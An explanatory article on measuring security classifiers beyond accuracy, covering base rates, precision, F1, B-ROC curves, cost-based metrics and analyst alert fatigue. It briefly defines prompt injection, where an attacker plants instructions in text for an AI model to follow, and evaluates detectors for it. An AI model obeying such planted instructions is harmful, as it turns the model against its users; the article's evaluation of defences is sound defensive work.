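# Measuring the Reliability of Security Classifiers Beyond Accuracy

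## Security classifiers and what accuracy measures

A security classifier labels inputs as attack or benign in a setting where attackers adapt to it. Examples include antivirus scanners, phishing filters, network intrusion detectors and the newer filters that screen the inputs and outputs of AI models. Most learn from labelled examples of past attacks and ordinary activity. Before anyone relies on a classifier, its developers test it on further labelled examples and report how well it did.

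Accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, is one of the most often reported figures. It is easy to compute and understand, but it is badly misleading for attack detection because a detector that never raises an alarm can have higher accuracy than a useful one.

### From input to verdict

Security classifiers follow much the same steps in every domain. The classifier extracts measurable properties, called features, from an input such as a file or a message. It uses them to compute a score, which is higher the more the input resembles known attacks. If the score exceeds a threshold that an operator set in advance, the classifier labels the input an attack and raises an alarm. Otherwise, it lets the input pass as benign. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

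Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, experimented with DREBIN, which detects malware in Android apps. Its features include the web addresses that occur in an app. The learning method they used gives each feature a weight, which is positive for features typical of malware and negative for features typical of benign apps. An app's score is the sum of its features' weights.

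On an industrial network, a classifier's input can be a single packet. The most common public dataset in the field, according to *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts et al., 2023), comes from a miniature gas pipeline whose devices communicate using Modbus, a protocol for industrial controllers. A detector receives each packet's function code and pressure reading, then classifies the packet as normal operation or part of an attack, such as a command that changes the target pressure.

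Prompt screening is the newest of these jobs. An AI model reads text from its users and often from emails, web pages and other software. An attacker can plant instructions in that text for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) lists two released products that look for it, ProtectAI's classifier and Meta's Prompt-Guard family. The input is a piece of text, and a common threshold is 0.5, which is the default for every detector in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), another evaluation of such products.

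### The four outcomes

Set the verdict against the truth and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Input is an attack** | True positive (TP): a detected attack | False negative (FN): a miss, or Type II error |
| **Input is benign** | False positive (FP): a false alarm, or Type I error | True negative (TN): a benign input that passes |

Some detectors also sort attacks into types. Their results fit the same table if every verdict other than "benign" counts as an alarm. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, under which mistaking one type of attack for another does not count as a miss.

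The terms "Type I" and "Type II" come from statistical testing, which starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that is rejected only if there is enough evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. In attack detection the null hypothesis is, by convention, "this input is benign", so a false alarm is a Type I error and a miss is a Type II error. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (2026) gives "Type I error rate" as another name for the false-alarm rate. If the null hypothesis were "this input is an attack", the two names would be swapped.

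Four quantities follow from the counts in the table:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all inputs that get the right verdict.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign inputs that set off an alarm.
- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that set off an alarm. Many papers call it recall.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all inputs that are attacks.

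The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags. It differs from the share of alarms that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate. At a given threshold, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate together are the classifier's operating point.

A little algebra connects all four:

accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

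Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on attacks and performance on benign inputs, with weights set by the base rate of attacks. If one input in ten thousand is an attack, performance on attacks gets a weight of 0.0001.

### Two detectors, and one that does nothing

A hypothetical network has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its owner can choose between two detectors. Detector A has a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. Detector B raises far fewer alarms, with a detection rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.00005. The last column shows a detector that never raises an alarm, for comparison.

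| One day | Detector A | Detector B | Never an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 50 | 0 |
| All errors | about 1,010 | about 90 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.899% | 99.991% | 99.990% |

B has the highest accuracy, followed by the silent detector and then A, even though A finds 90 of the day's 100 attacks and the silent detector finds none.

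This happens because A removes 90 of the silent detector's 100 errors but adds about 1,000 of its own. A detector is more accurate than a silent one only when it raises more true alarms than false ones. B does so narrowly, with 60 true alarms and 50 false ones, so it makes only ten fewer errors than the silent detector. An engineer who tuned A's threshold for the highest accuracy would do harm, because setting it so high that A never fired would raise its accuracy from 99.899% to 99.990%.

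Whether A is the better choice depends on how serious a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. A detects 30 more attacks, but someone has to investigate its thousand false alarms every day. The objection to accuracy is that it ranks a useful detector below a useless one regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

Accuracy shows the same insensitivity on real data. Arp and colleagues trained and tested their DREBIN classifier on two collections of apps. Both contained the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, plus 1,000 malicious apps that came from Chinese app stores in one collection and from Google Play in the other. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the Google Play malware (0.980, compared with 0.994), but the detection rate fell from 0.964 to 0.846, so the share of malware missed more than quadrupled. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy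 of about 0.909 on either collection. The address play.google.com was one of the strongest signs of a benign app, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to tell app stores apart.

### What accuracy takes for granted

Security classifiers lack three conditions that make accuracy a good measure for simpler tasks, such as sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In that task, both kinds of mistake are equally annoying, the test photographs can have the same mix as the ones people will upload, and nobody disguises a cat as a dog to fool the program.

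Accuracy gives a missed attack and a false alarm equal weight. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reconstruct a comparison in which this matters. A quantum support vector machine (a classifier that does part of its computation on a quantum computer or a simulation of one) had a false-alarm rate of 3.329%, against 6.875% for random forest, a standard method. Its detection rate was slightly lower, at 93.682% against 93.955%. Each test had 9,251 benign inputs and 11,332 attacks, so the quantum detector raised 328 fewer false alarms and missed 31 more attacks. This gives it an accuracy of 95.0%, against 93.6% for random forest, but it is an improvement only if a missed attack does less harm than about ten false alarms.

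Test accuracy also carries over to actual use only if the proportion of attacks is the same in both. On a test set that is half attacks and half benign events, detector A would score about 95% and detector B about 80%, which reverses their earlier order even though neither detector has changed. A is more accurate than B only when attacks make up more than about 0.32% of events, or one in every 317.

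Test sets tend to contain a much higher share of attacks than that. In the gas pipeline data that Lamberts and colleagues describe, 60,048 of 214,580 packets are attacks, or 28%. One of the prompt-injection sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 2,435 texts with an injection and 1,200 without, but the paper points out that benign text is far more common in actual use, and it reports false-alarm and detection rates for that reason. By contrast, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) discusses a system, MCP-Guard, whose developers report 96.01% accuracy for its detector on a balanced test set but no usable false-alarm rate. That accuracy is compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 8%. A service that receives a million benign prompts a day could therefore have anywhere from no false alarms to about 80,000 daily.

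Realistic proportions are hard to choose because often nobody outside industry knows them. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of Android malware datasets, uses the common assumption that 10% of apps are malicious, but acknowledges that this estimate dates from 2019 and may no longer hold. The proportion also affects measures other than accuracy. With the number of malicious apps fixed at 19,645, the study compared a test collection that was 42% malware with one that was 10% malware. It scored five detectors on a measure that combines precision and detection rate and averages them over time. All five scored lower on the more realistic 10% collection, and one scored 0.27 instead of 0.55.

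Finally, for any classifier, a test result predicts future results only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Attackers break this condition by changing what they do. Suppose the ten attacks that detector A misses each day share a trick, and the other attackers copy it. Now A misses all 100. Its detection rate has fallen from 0.90 to zero, but its accuracy has only fallen from 99.899% to 99.890%, so an operator watching only the accuracy would have no reason to worry.

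### How common the problem is in published work

Security researchers have known about these problems for a long time, but for a while it was unclear how much difference the knowledge had made. To find out, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers on machine learning in security, drawn from the previous ten years of the field's four leading conferences, for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers read every paper, a third helped settle disputes, and they gave the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

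Of the 30 papers, 33% used unsuitable performance measures, and more than half did so at least in part. The base rate fallacy, interpreting results as if attacks were not rare, appeared in 10%. It is counted separately because a paper can report suitable figures and then misread them. Attacks on the classifier itself were ignored in 17% of the papers, and at least partly ignored in more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

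Thirty papers is a small sample, and the reviewers picked them to cover many topics, so the percentages are rough. But the people under review mostly accepted the diagnosis. Of the 135 authors whom the team contacted, 49 replied; 69% of them agreed that unsuitable measures occur frequently in security papers, and 77% said so of the base rate fallacy. (A shorter version, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, repeats the 2022 figures and is not a new count.)

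Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on the same terms. Some of the same researchers worked on the closest follow-up, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which found at least one pitfall in each of 72 papers on large language models and security. But its new list of nine pitfalls leaves out both performance measures and base rates, so it doesn't show whether practice has improved on either.

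A much larger survey by Lamberts and colleagues looked only at which measures papers report. It covered 609 papers, published up to December 2022, that propose intrusion detectors for industrial systems. Only 59 (9.7%) print the full table of outcomes, from which a reader could calculate every quantity defined above. Another 157 give no quantitative measure. At least a fifth of the papers that report a detection rate give no measure that depends on benign inputs passing correctly, so a detector that raised an alarm at every packet would look perfect in those papers.

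More recent reviews suggest that reporting is improving slowly. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), which covers work from 2020 to 2025, found that accuracy is still commonly used but that most articles now report other measures alongside it. False-alarm and miss rates are still rare. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried to recover both rates, at the same operating point, from papers on quantum machine learning for intrusion detection. They succeeded for five of the 15 papers whose methods they could access, though they warn against treating their collection as representative of the field. Reporting is a little better for prompt screening, but the sample is very small. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* compares six published defences, and three of them have a usable false-alarm rate, each measured under different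 conditions.

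## How often an alarm is right when attacks are rare

Analysts who see an alarm need to know how likely it is to be an attack. This probability is the classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. Precision depends on the base rate of attacks, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm:

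P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

The top of the fraction is b × d. An alarm comes either from an attack, with probability b × d, or from a benign input, with probability (1 − b) × f. P(alarm) is the sum of the two, so:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is TP / (TP + FP). On the hypothetical network, detector A raises 90 real alarms and roughly 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision is about 8%, or one real attack in every twelve alarms. Detector B raises 60 real alarms and 50 false ones a day, so its precision is about 55%.

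The ratio of real alarms to false ones is often easier to work with:

real alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first fraction describes the environment, and the second describes the classifier. Detector A is 900 times as likely to raise an alarm on an attack as on a benign event. But the network has 9,999 benign events for every attack, so A raises about eleven false alarms for each real one. A would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.00009, instead of 0.001, for half its alarms to be real.

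### Axelsson's analysis

Axelsson applied this formula in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) to a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that each day the installation produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. He then asked what share of alarms would be real, which he called the Bayesian detection rate.

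| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00001 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.00001 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | about 2% |

(An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, prints the first result as "0.66%", but its next words make clear that two thirds is meant.)

Axelsson groups a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 raises about one false alarm a day alongside the two real ones. At a rate of 0.001, it raises about 100 false alarms a day alongside the same two.

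The false-alarm rate affects the ratio of real to false alarms far more than the detection rate does, because the formula multiplies the false-alarm rate by 0.99998 and the detection rate by only 0.00002. Raising the detection rate from 0.7 to its maximum of 1.0 increases the ratio by 43%, whereas raising the false-alarm rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 cuts it by a factor of 100. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

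Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

His inputs were guesses, as he acknowledged, and the result also depends on the unit of analysis. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 means 100 false alarms a day if the detector judges events of ten records, but 1,000 if it judges single records. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, therefore ask designers to specify the unit of analysis along with the expected likelihood of an attack. Whatever the exact figures, the argument holds wherever benign inputs vastly outnumber attacks.

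Axelsson also compared his requirement, a detection rate of 0.7 at a false-alarm rate of 0.00001, with published test results. A few detectors came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. Several others had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those tests are more than 25 years old, so they are weak evidence about current products.

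### What false alarms do to analysts

Low precision is a problem only if people cannot cope with it. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false, and he thought even this was generous. He expected that at 2% precision officers would stop caring about alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

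Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran one. Participants, recruited mostly through computing mailing lists and security courses at a university, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. They had to decide which alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. For one group, 25 of the alarms were false, and for the other, 43 were. (The paper calls these false-alarm rates of 50% and 86%, but they are shares of alarms, not of benign inputs.)

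Among the 51 participants whose results counted, the two groups were about equally good at recognising real attacks. The median participant escalated 83% of them in the first group and 86% in the second. But the second group took 40% longer, and its median participant was right in 33% of escalations, compared with 80% in the first group.

Much of that last difference is the base-rate effect again. An analyst who reviews alarms is in effect a second detector, whose base rate is the precision of the first. If an analyst escalates 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones, about 80% of the escalations would be correct in the first group, but only about 39% would be correct in the second, with exactly the same skill. The experimenters observed results close to these, and the average share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups (75% and 76%). The experiment is therefore good evidence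 that false alarms waste time, but weak evidence that they make people worse at judging alarms. It also lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show the effect of months of false alarms. Layman and Roden mention an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection did get worse, but only when 99% of the signals were false.

Evidence from working analysts comes mainly from interviews. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. In separate interviews with 21 practitioners, some described the tedium of checking alarms, which the researchers link to burnout and desensitisation.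 Both samples are small and non-random.

The "99%" in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviewees distinguished false alarms in the narrow sense, where the tool made a mistake, from "benign triggers", where the alarm correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps. Both kinds of alarm take up an analyst's time, and both count as false alarms under the definition used here, since the input is benign. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers. The distinction may help explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major issue.

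In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed logs of 115 million network alerts sent to the security team of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The nine-member team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although a router handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% came from attempted attacks that failed.

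Precision here depends heavily on what counts as an attack. It is 0.01% if only successful break-ins count, but at least 27% for the same alerts if failed attempts count as well. Axelsson's scenario counted attempted intrusions, so the larger figure is the closer comparison. Which figure matters in practice depends on what the team would do with an alert about a failed attempt. Yang and colleagues also found that, despite their volume, the network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

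None of this directly tests Axelsson's claim that people start to ignore alarms. The best-known case that fits the claim is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, where a detection tool raised an alarm about the malware and the security team took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but this is conjecture. It seems well established that analysts receive more alerts than they can comfortably handle. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still describes the low base rate as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

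One response is to rank alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored alerts using simple signs of risk, such as whether several different rules had fired on the same machine within a short time. Analysts would start with the highest score and work down until they ran out of time. Across eight datasets, the researchers found that a real alert outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity level alone. This should raise the precision of the alerts that analysts read, but the size of the gain depends on how rare real alerts are.

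### Plotting precision when the base rate is uncertain

All these calculations require a base rate, which operators rarely know. The rate can also change from month to month, partly because attackers decide how often to attack. Cárdenas and Baras proposed a graph for this situation, called the Bayesian receiver operating characteristic (B-ROC) curve.

It is a modification of the ordinary ROC curve, which plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The B-ROC curve keeps the detection rate on the vertical axis but puts 1 − precision, the share of alarms that are false, on the horizontal axis. Each point on the ROC curve keeps its height and moves sideways to

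1 − precision = ((1 − b) × f) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends on the base rate b, so each base rate has its own curve. Cárdenas and Baras draw seven curves for one intrusion detector, for base rates from 0.1 down to 0.0000001. As attacks become rarer, the curves move right, towards the edge of the graph where every alarm is false.

Detectors A and B each have one fixed threshold, so each contributes a single point per base rate, always at a height of 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B:

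| Base rate | False share of A's alarms | False share of B's alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 89% |

Suppose the network's owner believes that the base rate is in this range but cannot narrow it down. Detector A's alarms are mostly false across the whole range. Detector B's are mostly real at the top of the range and mostly false at the bottom, so it would be worth learning more about the base rate before buying B.

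Cárdenas and Baras preferred this graph for two reasons. The first is that people have no feel for very small false-alarm rates. They struggle to judge whether 0.001 is much better than 0.005, but easily understand that nine alarms in ten will be false. Cárdenas and Baras also considered the share of benign inputs among those that raise no alarm, but found it equally hard to interpret because it is always close to 1 when attacks are rare. For detector A it is 99.999%, and even for a detector that never raises an alarm it is 99.99%.

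The B-ROC graph was also designed to handle uncertainty about the base rate. An earlier kind of graph marked lines of equal precision on an ordinary ROC curve, but those lines are valid for only one base rate. The B-ROC graph shows several base rates at once and lets the user judge the trade-off between missed attacks and wasted effort. It assumes that the detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same as the base rate changes. That assumption can fail if, for instance, a surge in attacks consists mainly of a new kind that the classifier detects poorly.

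### Why precision and F1 do not carry over from a balanced test

Many papers report precision directly, often together with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either of them is low. It ignores true negatives, which is an advantage over accuracy when attacks are rare: a detector that never raises an alarm gets an F1 of zero. But F1 contains precision and therefore inherits its dependence on the base rate. Here are both detectors, with no change to either of them, on inputs with three different shares of attacks:

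| Share of attacks | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.95 | 99.99% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.90 | 99% | 0.75 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.15 | 55% | 0.57 |

On a balanced test set, A's precision is 99.9%. That measurement is correct, but on the hypothetical network more than nine in ten of A's alarms would be false. A also has a higher F1 than B on the balanced set but a lower one in use, and the ranking switches at a base rate of about one attack in 540 inputs. A detector that raises an alarm at every input has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set but only 0.0002 at a base rate of 0.01%.

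The Android malware detectors in *Beyond the TESSERACT* scored lower on the collection with the more realistic share of malware, partly because more benign apps produce more false alarms for the same number of detected attacks.

Readers can often correct for an unrealistic test set themselves. If a paper gives the precision, the detection rate and the share of attacks in its test set, the false-alarm rate follows:

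f = d × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision

For example, a classifier with a precision of 0.98 and a detection rate of 0.95 on a balanced set has a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. With a base rate of 0.01%, the first formula then gives a precision of about 0.5%, or one real attack in every 200 alarms.

The method fails when the published precision is too close to 1. Rounded to two decimal places, A and B both have a precision of 1.00 on the balanced set, although A's false-alarm rate is 20 times B's. The rounded figure alone omits the information that matters most when attacks are rare, so papers need to report the false-alarm rate separately.

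## Putting a cost on false alarms and missed attacks

Most of detector A's alarms are false, but A could still be a better purchase than B if a missed attack does enough damage. To decide, the owner needs to put a cost on each false alarm and each missed attack.

### Expected cost

With b as the base rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the average loss per input is:

expected cost = b × (1 − d) × price of a miss + (1 − b) × f × price of a false alarm

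Correct verdicts cost nothing in this formula. Suppose that a false alarm wastes $10 of an analyst's time and a missed attack does $1,000 of damage. The daily costs on the hypothetical network are then:

| One day | Detector A | Detector B | Never an alarm | Alarm at every event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| False alarms | about $10,000 | about $500 | $0 | about $10,000,000 |
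| Total | about $20,000 | about $40,500 | $100,000 | about $10,000,000 |

A's errors cost half as much in total as B's, although B has the higher accuracy and, at this base rate, the higher F1. Ranking detectors by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost only when a false alarm and a missed attack cost the same.

The ranking depends on the ratio of the two prices, not on their size in dollars. A misses 30 fewer attacks than B and raises about 950 more false alarms, so the two tie when a miss costs as much as 950 / 30, or about 32, false alarms. The same arithmetic gives the cheapest choice at every price ratio:

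| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Never raise an alarm |
| 0.83 to 32 | Detector B |
| 32 to about 100,000 | Detector A |
| Above about 100,000 | Treat every event as an attack |

These boundaries move with the base rate. If attacks were ten times rarer, A and B would tie when a miss costs about 317 times as much as a false alarm, instead of 32 times. Dividing the base rate by ten has almost exactly the same effect on the ranking as dividing the cost of a miss by ten.

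Because the two quantities work together, an owner who is unsure of both can put them on a single axis. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, explains a graph that does this, the cost curve. With r as the price of a miss divided by the price of a false alarm, one common version has the horizontal axis

x = (b × r) / (b × r + 1 − b)

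and the vertical axis shows expected cost as a share of what it would cost to get every input wrong:

y = (1 − d) × x + f × (1 − x)

A detector with a fixed threshold is a straight line on this graph. Its height is the false-alarm rate at the left edge, where only false alarms matter, and the miss rate at the right edge. The lines for A and B cross at x = 0.0032. The hypothetical network, with a price ratio of 100, is at x = 0.0099, where A's line is lower. To choose between A and B, the owner only needs to know whether x is above or below the crossing.

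### The rule for choosing a threshold

The same prices determine where an operator should set the threshold. Consider all the inputs that receive a certain score, and let p be the share of them that are attacks. Letting such an input pass costs p × price of a miss on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × price of a false alarm. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

At 100 to 1, the operator should raise an alarm at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack.

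Few detectors produce scores that are reliable probabilities, but the operator can apply the rule to measured rates instead. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each step increases the detection rate by more than (1 − b) / (b × r) times the increase in the false-alarm rate. On the hypothetical network, that multiple is about 100. If A and B were the same detector at two thresholds, moving from B's threshold to A's would raise the detection rate by 0.30 and the false-alarm rate by 0.00095. The first increase is about 316 times the second, so A's lower threshold is better.

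This standard is far more lenient than Axelsson's limit, which allows at most half of all alarms to be false. The difference arises because the cost formula assigns $10 to every false alarm, even the thousandth of the day, whereas Axelsson expected people to stop responding after too many. If A's analysts overlooked more than about 23% of the real attacks among its alarms, while B's analysts overlooked none, A would cost more than B. An owner who uses expected cost should therefore count the attacks that analysts overlook as well as those that raise no alarm.

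### When to overrule the detector

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended the calculation to include the operator's response. Their decision tree starts with the detector's report, alarm or no alarm. The operator then decides whether to respond, and only afterwards does it matter whether there was an attack. The operator can overrule the detector in either direction, and a sensible one picks the cheaper action in each case. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per input is then:

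min{r × b × (1 − d), (1 − b) × (1 − f)} + min{r × b × d, (1 − b) × f}

The first minimum covers inputs that raise no alarm. The operator either does nothing and suffers the missed attacks, or responds anyway and wastes effort on the benign inputs. The second minimum covers inputs that raise an alarm. The operator either ignores the alarm and suffers the detected attacks, or responds and wastes effort on the false alarms.

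On the hypothetical network, A's alarms are worth answering only if a missed attack costs more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio, an owner who already has A would save money by switching it off. Unlike a comparison between two detectors, the decision tree measures a detector's value against having no detector.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the method to two detectors that performed similarly to systems in the 1998 DARPA evaluation. The test environment imitated an air force base's network, with 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions in a day. They assumed that a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. The best setting for the stronger detector had a detection rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.00015. That means about 12 missed intrusions and 99 false alarms a day, which together cost as much as about 6,100 false alarms. With no detector, the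 43 intrusions would have cost the equivalent of 21,500 false alarms.

The best setting changed with the base rate. If fewer than one session in 15 million is an intrusion, the operator should ignore every alarm. Between that rate and one in a million, the operator should respond to alarms but use a stricter threshold that detects only 60% of intrusions. Above about one in 140, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion.

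The stronger detector's advantage also varied with how common intrusions were. It had a higher detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so it was never the worse choice. Its advantage peaked at 0.42 false alarms per session, when about one session in 240 was an intrusion, and disappeared once intrusions were common enough for the operator to respond to every session.

### The C-score

Many developers train a classifier without any reference to prices and then choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, proposed a replacement for that second step. Their C-score uses the precision and detection rate that developers already calculate, plus the price ratio r:

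C-score = (1 / precision − 1) × d + r × (1 − d)

The first term is the number of false alarms per attack, and the second is r times the number of misses per attack. The C-score is the total cost of errors, measured in false alarms, divided by the number of attacks. The best score is zero, and there is no upper limit. When r is 100, A scores 10 + 10 = 20 and B scores 0.5 + 40 = 40.5, the same ranking as in the table of daily costs. A detector that never raises an alarm scores r, here 100, so a detector that scores above r is worse than no detector.

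F1 reverses the ranking of A and B, scoring them 0.15 and 0.57. Using F1 also fixes r, the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, though few users would notice. An extra alarm raises F1 only if its chance of being real is more than half the current F1. The threshold rule puts this cutoff at 1 / (1 + r), so the threshold with the highest F1 is also the best threshold for an owner whose r is 2 / F1 − 1. If a detector's best F1 is 0.57, the implied r is about 2.5. An owner who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should set a much lower threshold.

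Even when a false alarm and a missed attack have the same cost, the C-score and F1 can rank detectors differently. Marwah and colleagues show that the C-score is then proportional to the number of errors, while the equivalent cost for F1 is proportional to the number of errors divided by the number of detected attacks. Detector A makes ten times as many errors as a detector that never raises an alarm, so its C-score is ten times worse. But its F1 is higher, because a detector that never raises an alarm has an F1 of zero.

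In tests on five security datasets with several ratios between the cost of a missed attack and the cost of a false alarm, choosing thresholds by C-score instead of F1 cut the cost of errors by up to 86%, and by 49% on average when the two costs were unequal. A saving was expected because the C-score thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, so the useful result is its size, which depends on the ratios tested. Marwah and colleagues note that these ratios can vary widely: a missed ransomware attack may cost several orders of magnitude more than a false alarm, but for port scanning (probing a machine for open connections) the two may cost about the same.

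The C-score uses precision measured on a test set, so it has the same weakness as F1 when the test set contains too many attacks. Suppose a miss costs ten false alarms. On the hypothetical network, B is better, with a C-score of 4.5 against A's 11 (lower is better). On a test set that is half attacks, A would score about 1 and B about 4, so the owner would wrongly buy A. Marwah and colleagues also derive a version of the score from the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which avoids the problem if the owner has a realistic base rate.

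### The Safety score

Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models*, wanted a measure of risk that they could easily explain to system administrators. They tested it on general intrusion detection and on the detection of injection attacks. Their score gives a weight to each of the four outcomes, including the correct ones:

Safety score = (w_TP × TP + w_TN × TN) / (w_TP × TP + w_TN × TN + w_FP × FP + w_FN × FN)

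The result is between 0 and 1, so it looks more familiar than a C-score of 20. When all four weights are equal, it is the same as accuracy.

The weights on correct verdicts distort the score. If a miss has a weight of 1,000, a false alarm 10 and each correct verdict 1, detector A scores 0.980 and B scores 0.961. Raising the weight of a correctly passed benign event from 1 to 10 lifts A to 0.998, although A makes the same errors and their weights are unchanged. Benign events are so numerous that they largely determine the score, as they do accuracy. If both correct verdicts have a weight of zero, every detector that makes an error scores zero.

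Petty, who studied the score for a US Army project on safety-critical machine learning, identified three gaps in its definition. The score uses counts from a single test set, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform at other base rates. The definition also gives no method for choosing the weights and tacitly assumes they are all positive. Petty fixed the base-rate problem by calculating the four counts from the detector's error rates and the user's estimate of the proportion of attacks.

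Petty suggested basing the weights on the severity categories in a US military safety standard. In his illustrative example, a false positive is "catastrophic", with a weight of 0.90, and a false negative is "critical", with a weight of 0.09. This reverses the usual order in security because his example classifier recognises military targets, where a false positive could mean firing at something that is not a target. The weights depend on how a classifier is used, so someone has to set them again for each use.

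### Whether anyone can know the prices

Ulvila and Gaffney advised that the cost of a false alarm should include the responder's time and any loss to users while the system runs slowly or is disconnected. The cost of a miss should include the damage done before anyone notices the intruder and the expense of restoring the system. They acknowledged that companies are reluctant to share such figures. Surveys can suggest a range, but Ulvila and Gaffney thought an organisation should analyse its own losses. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) offers a more detailed accounting framework, which combines the time taken to detect an attack and its impact on data and resources with the monetary cost of security components.

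Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006) argued in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* that cost-based comparisons cannot be objective, because security lacks good models of risk and people therefore set the costs subjectively. They proposed a measure from information theory that does not need costs.

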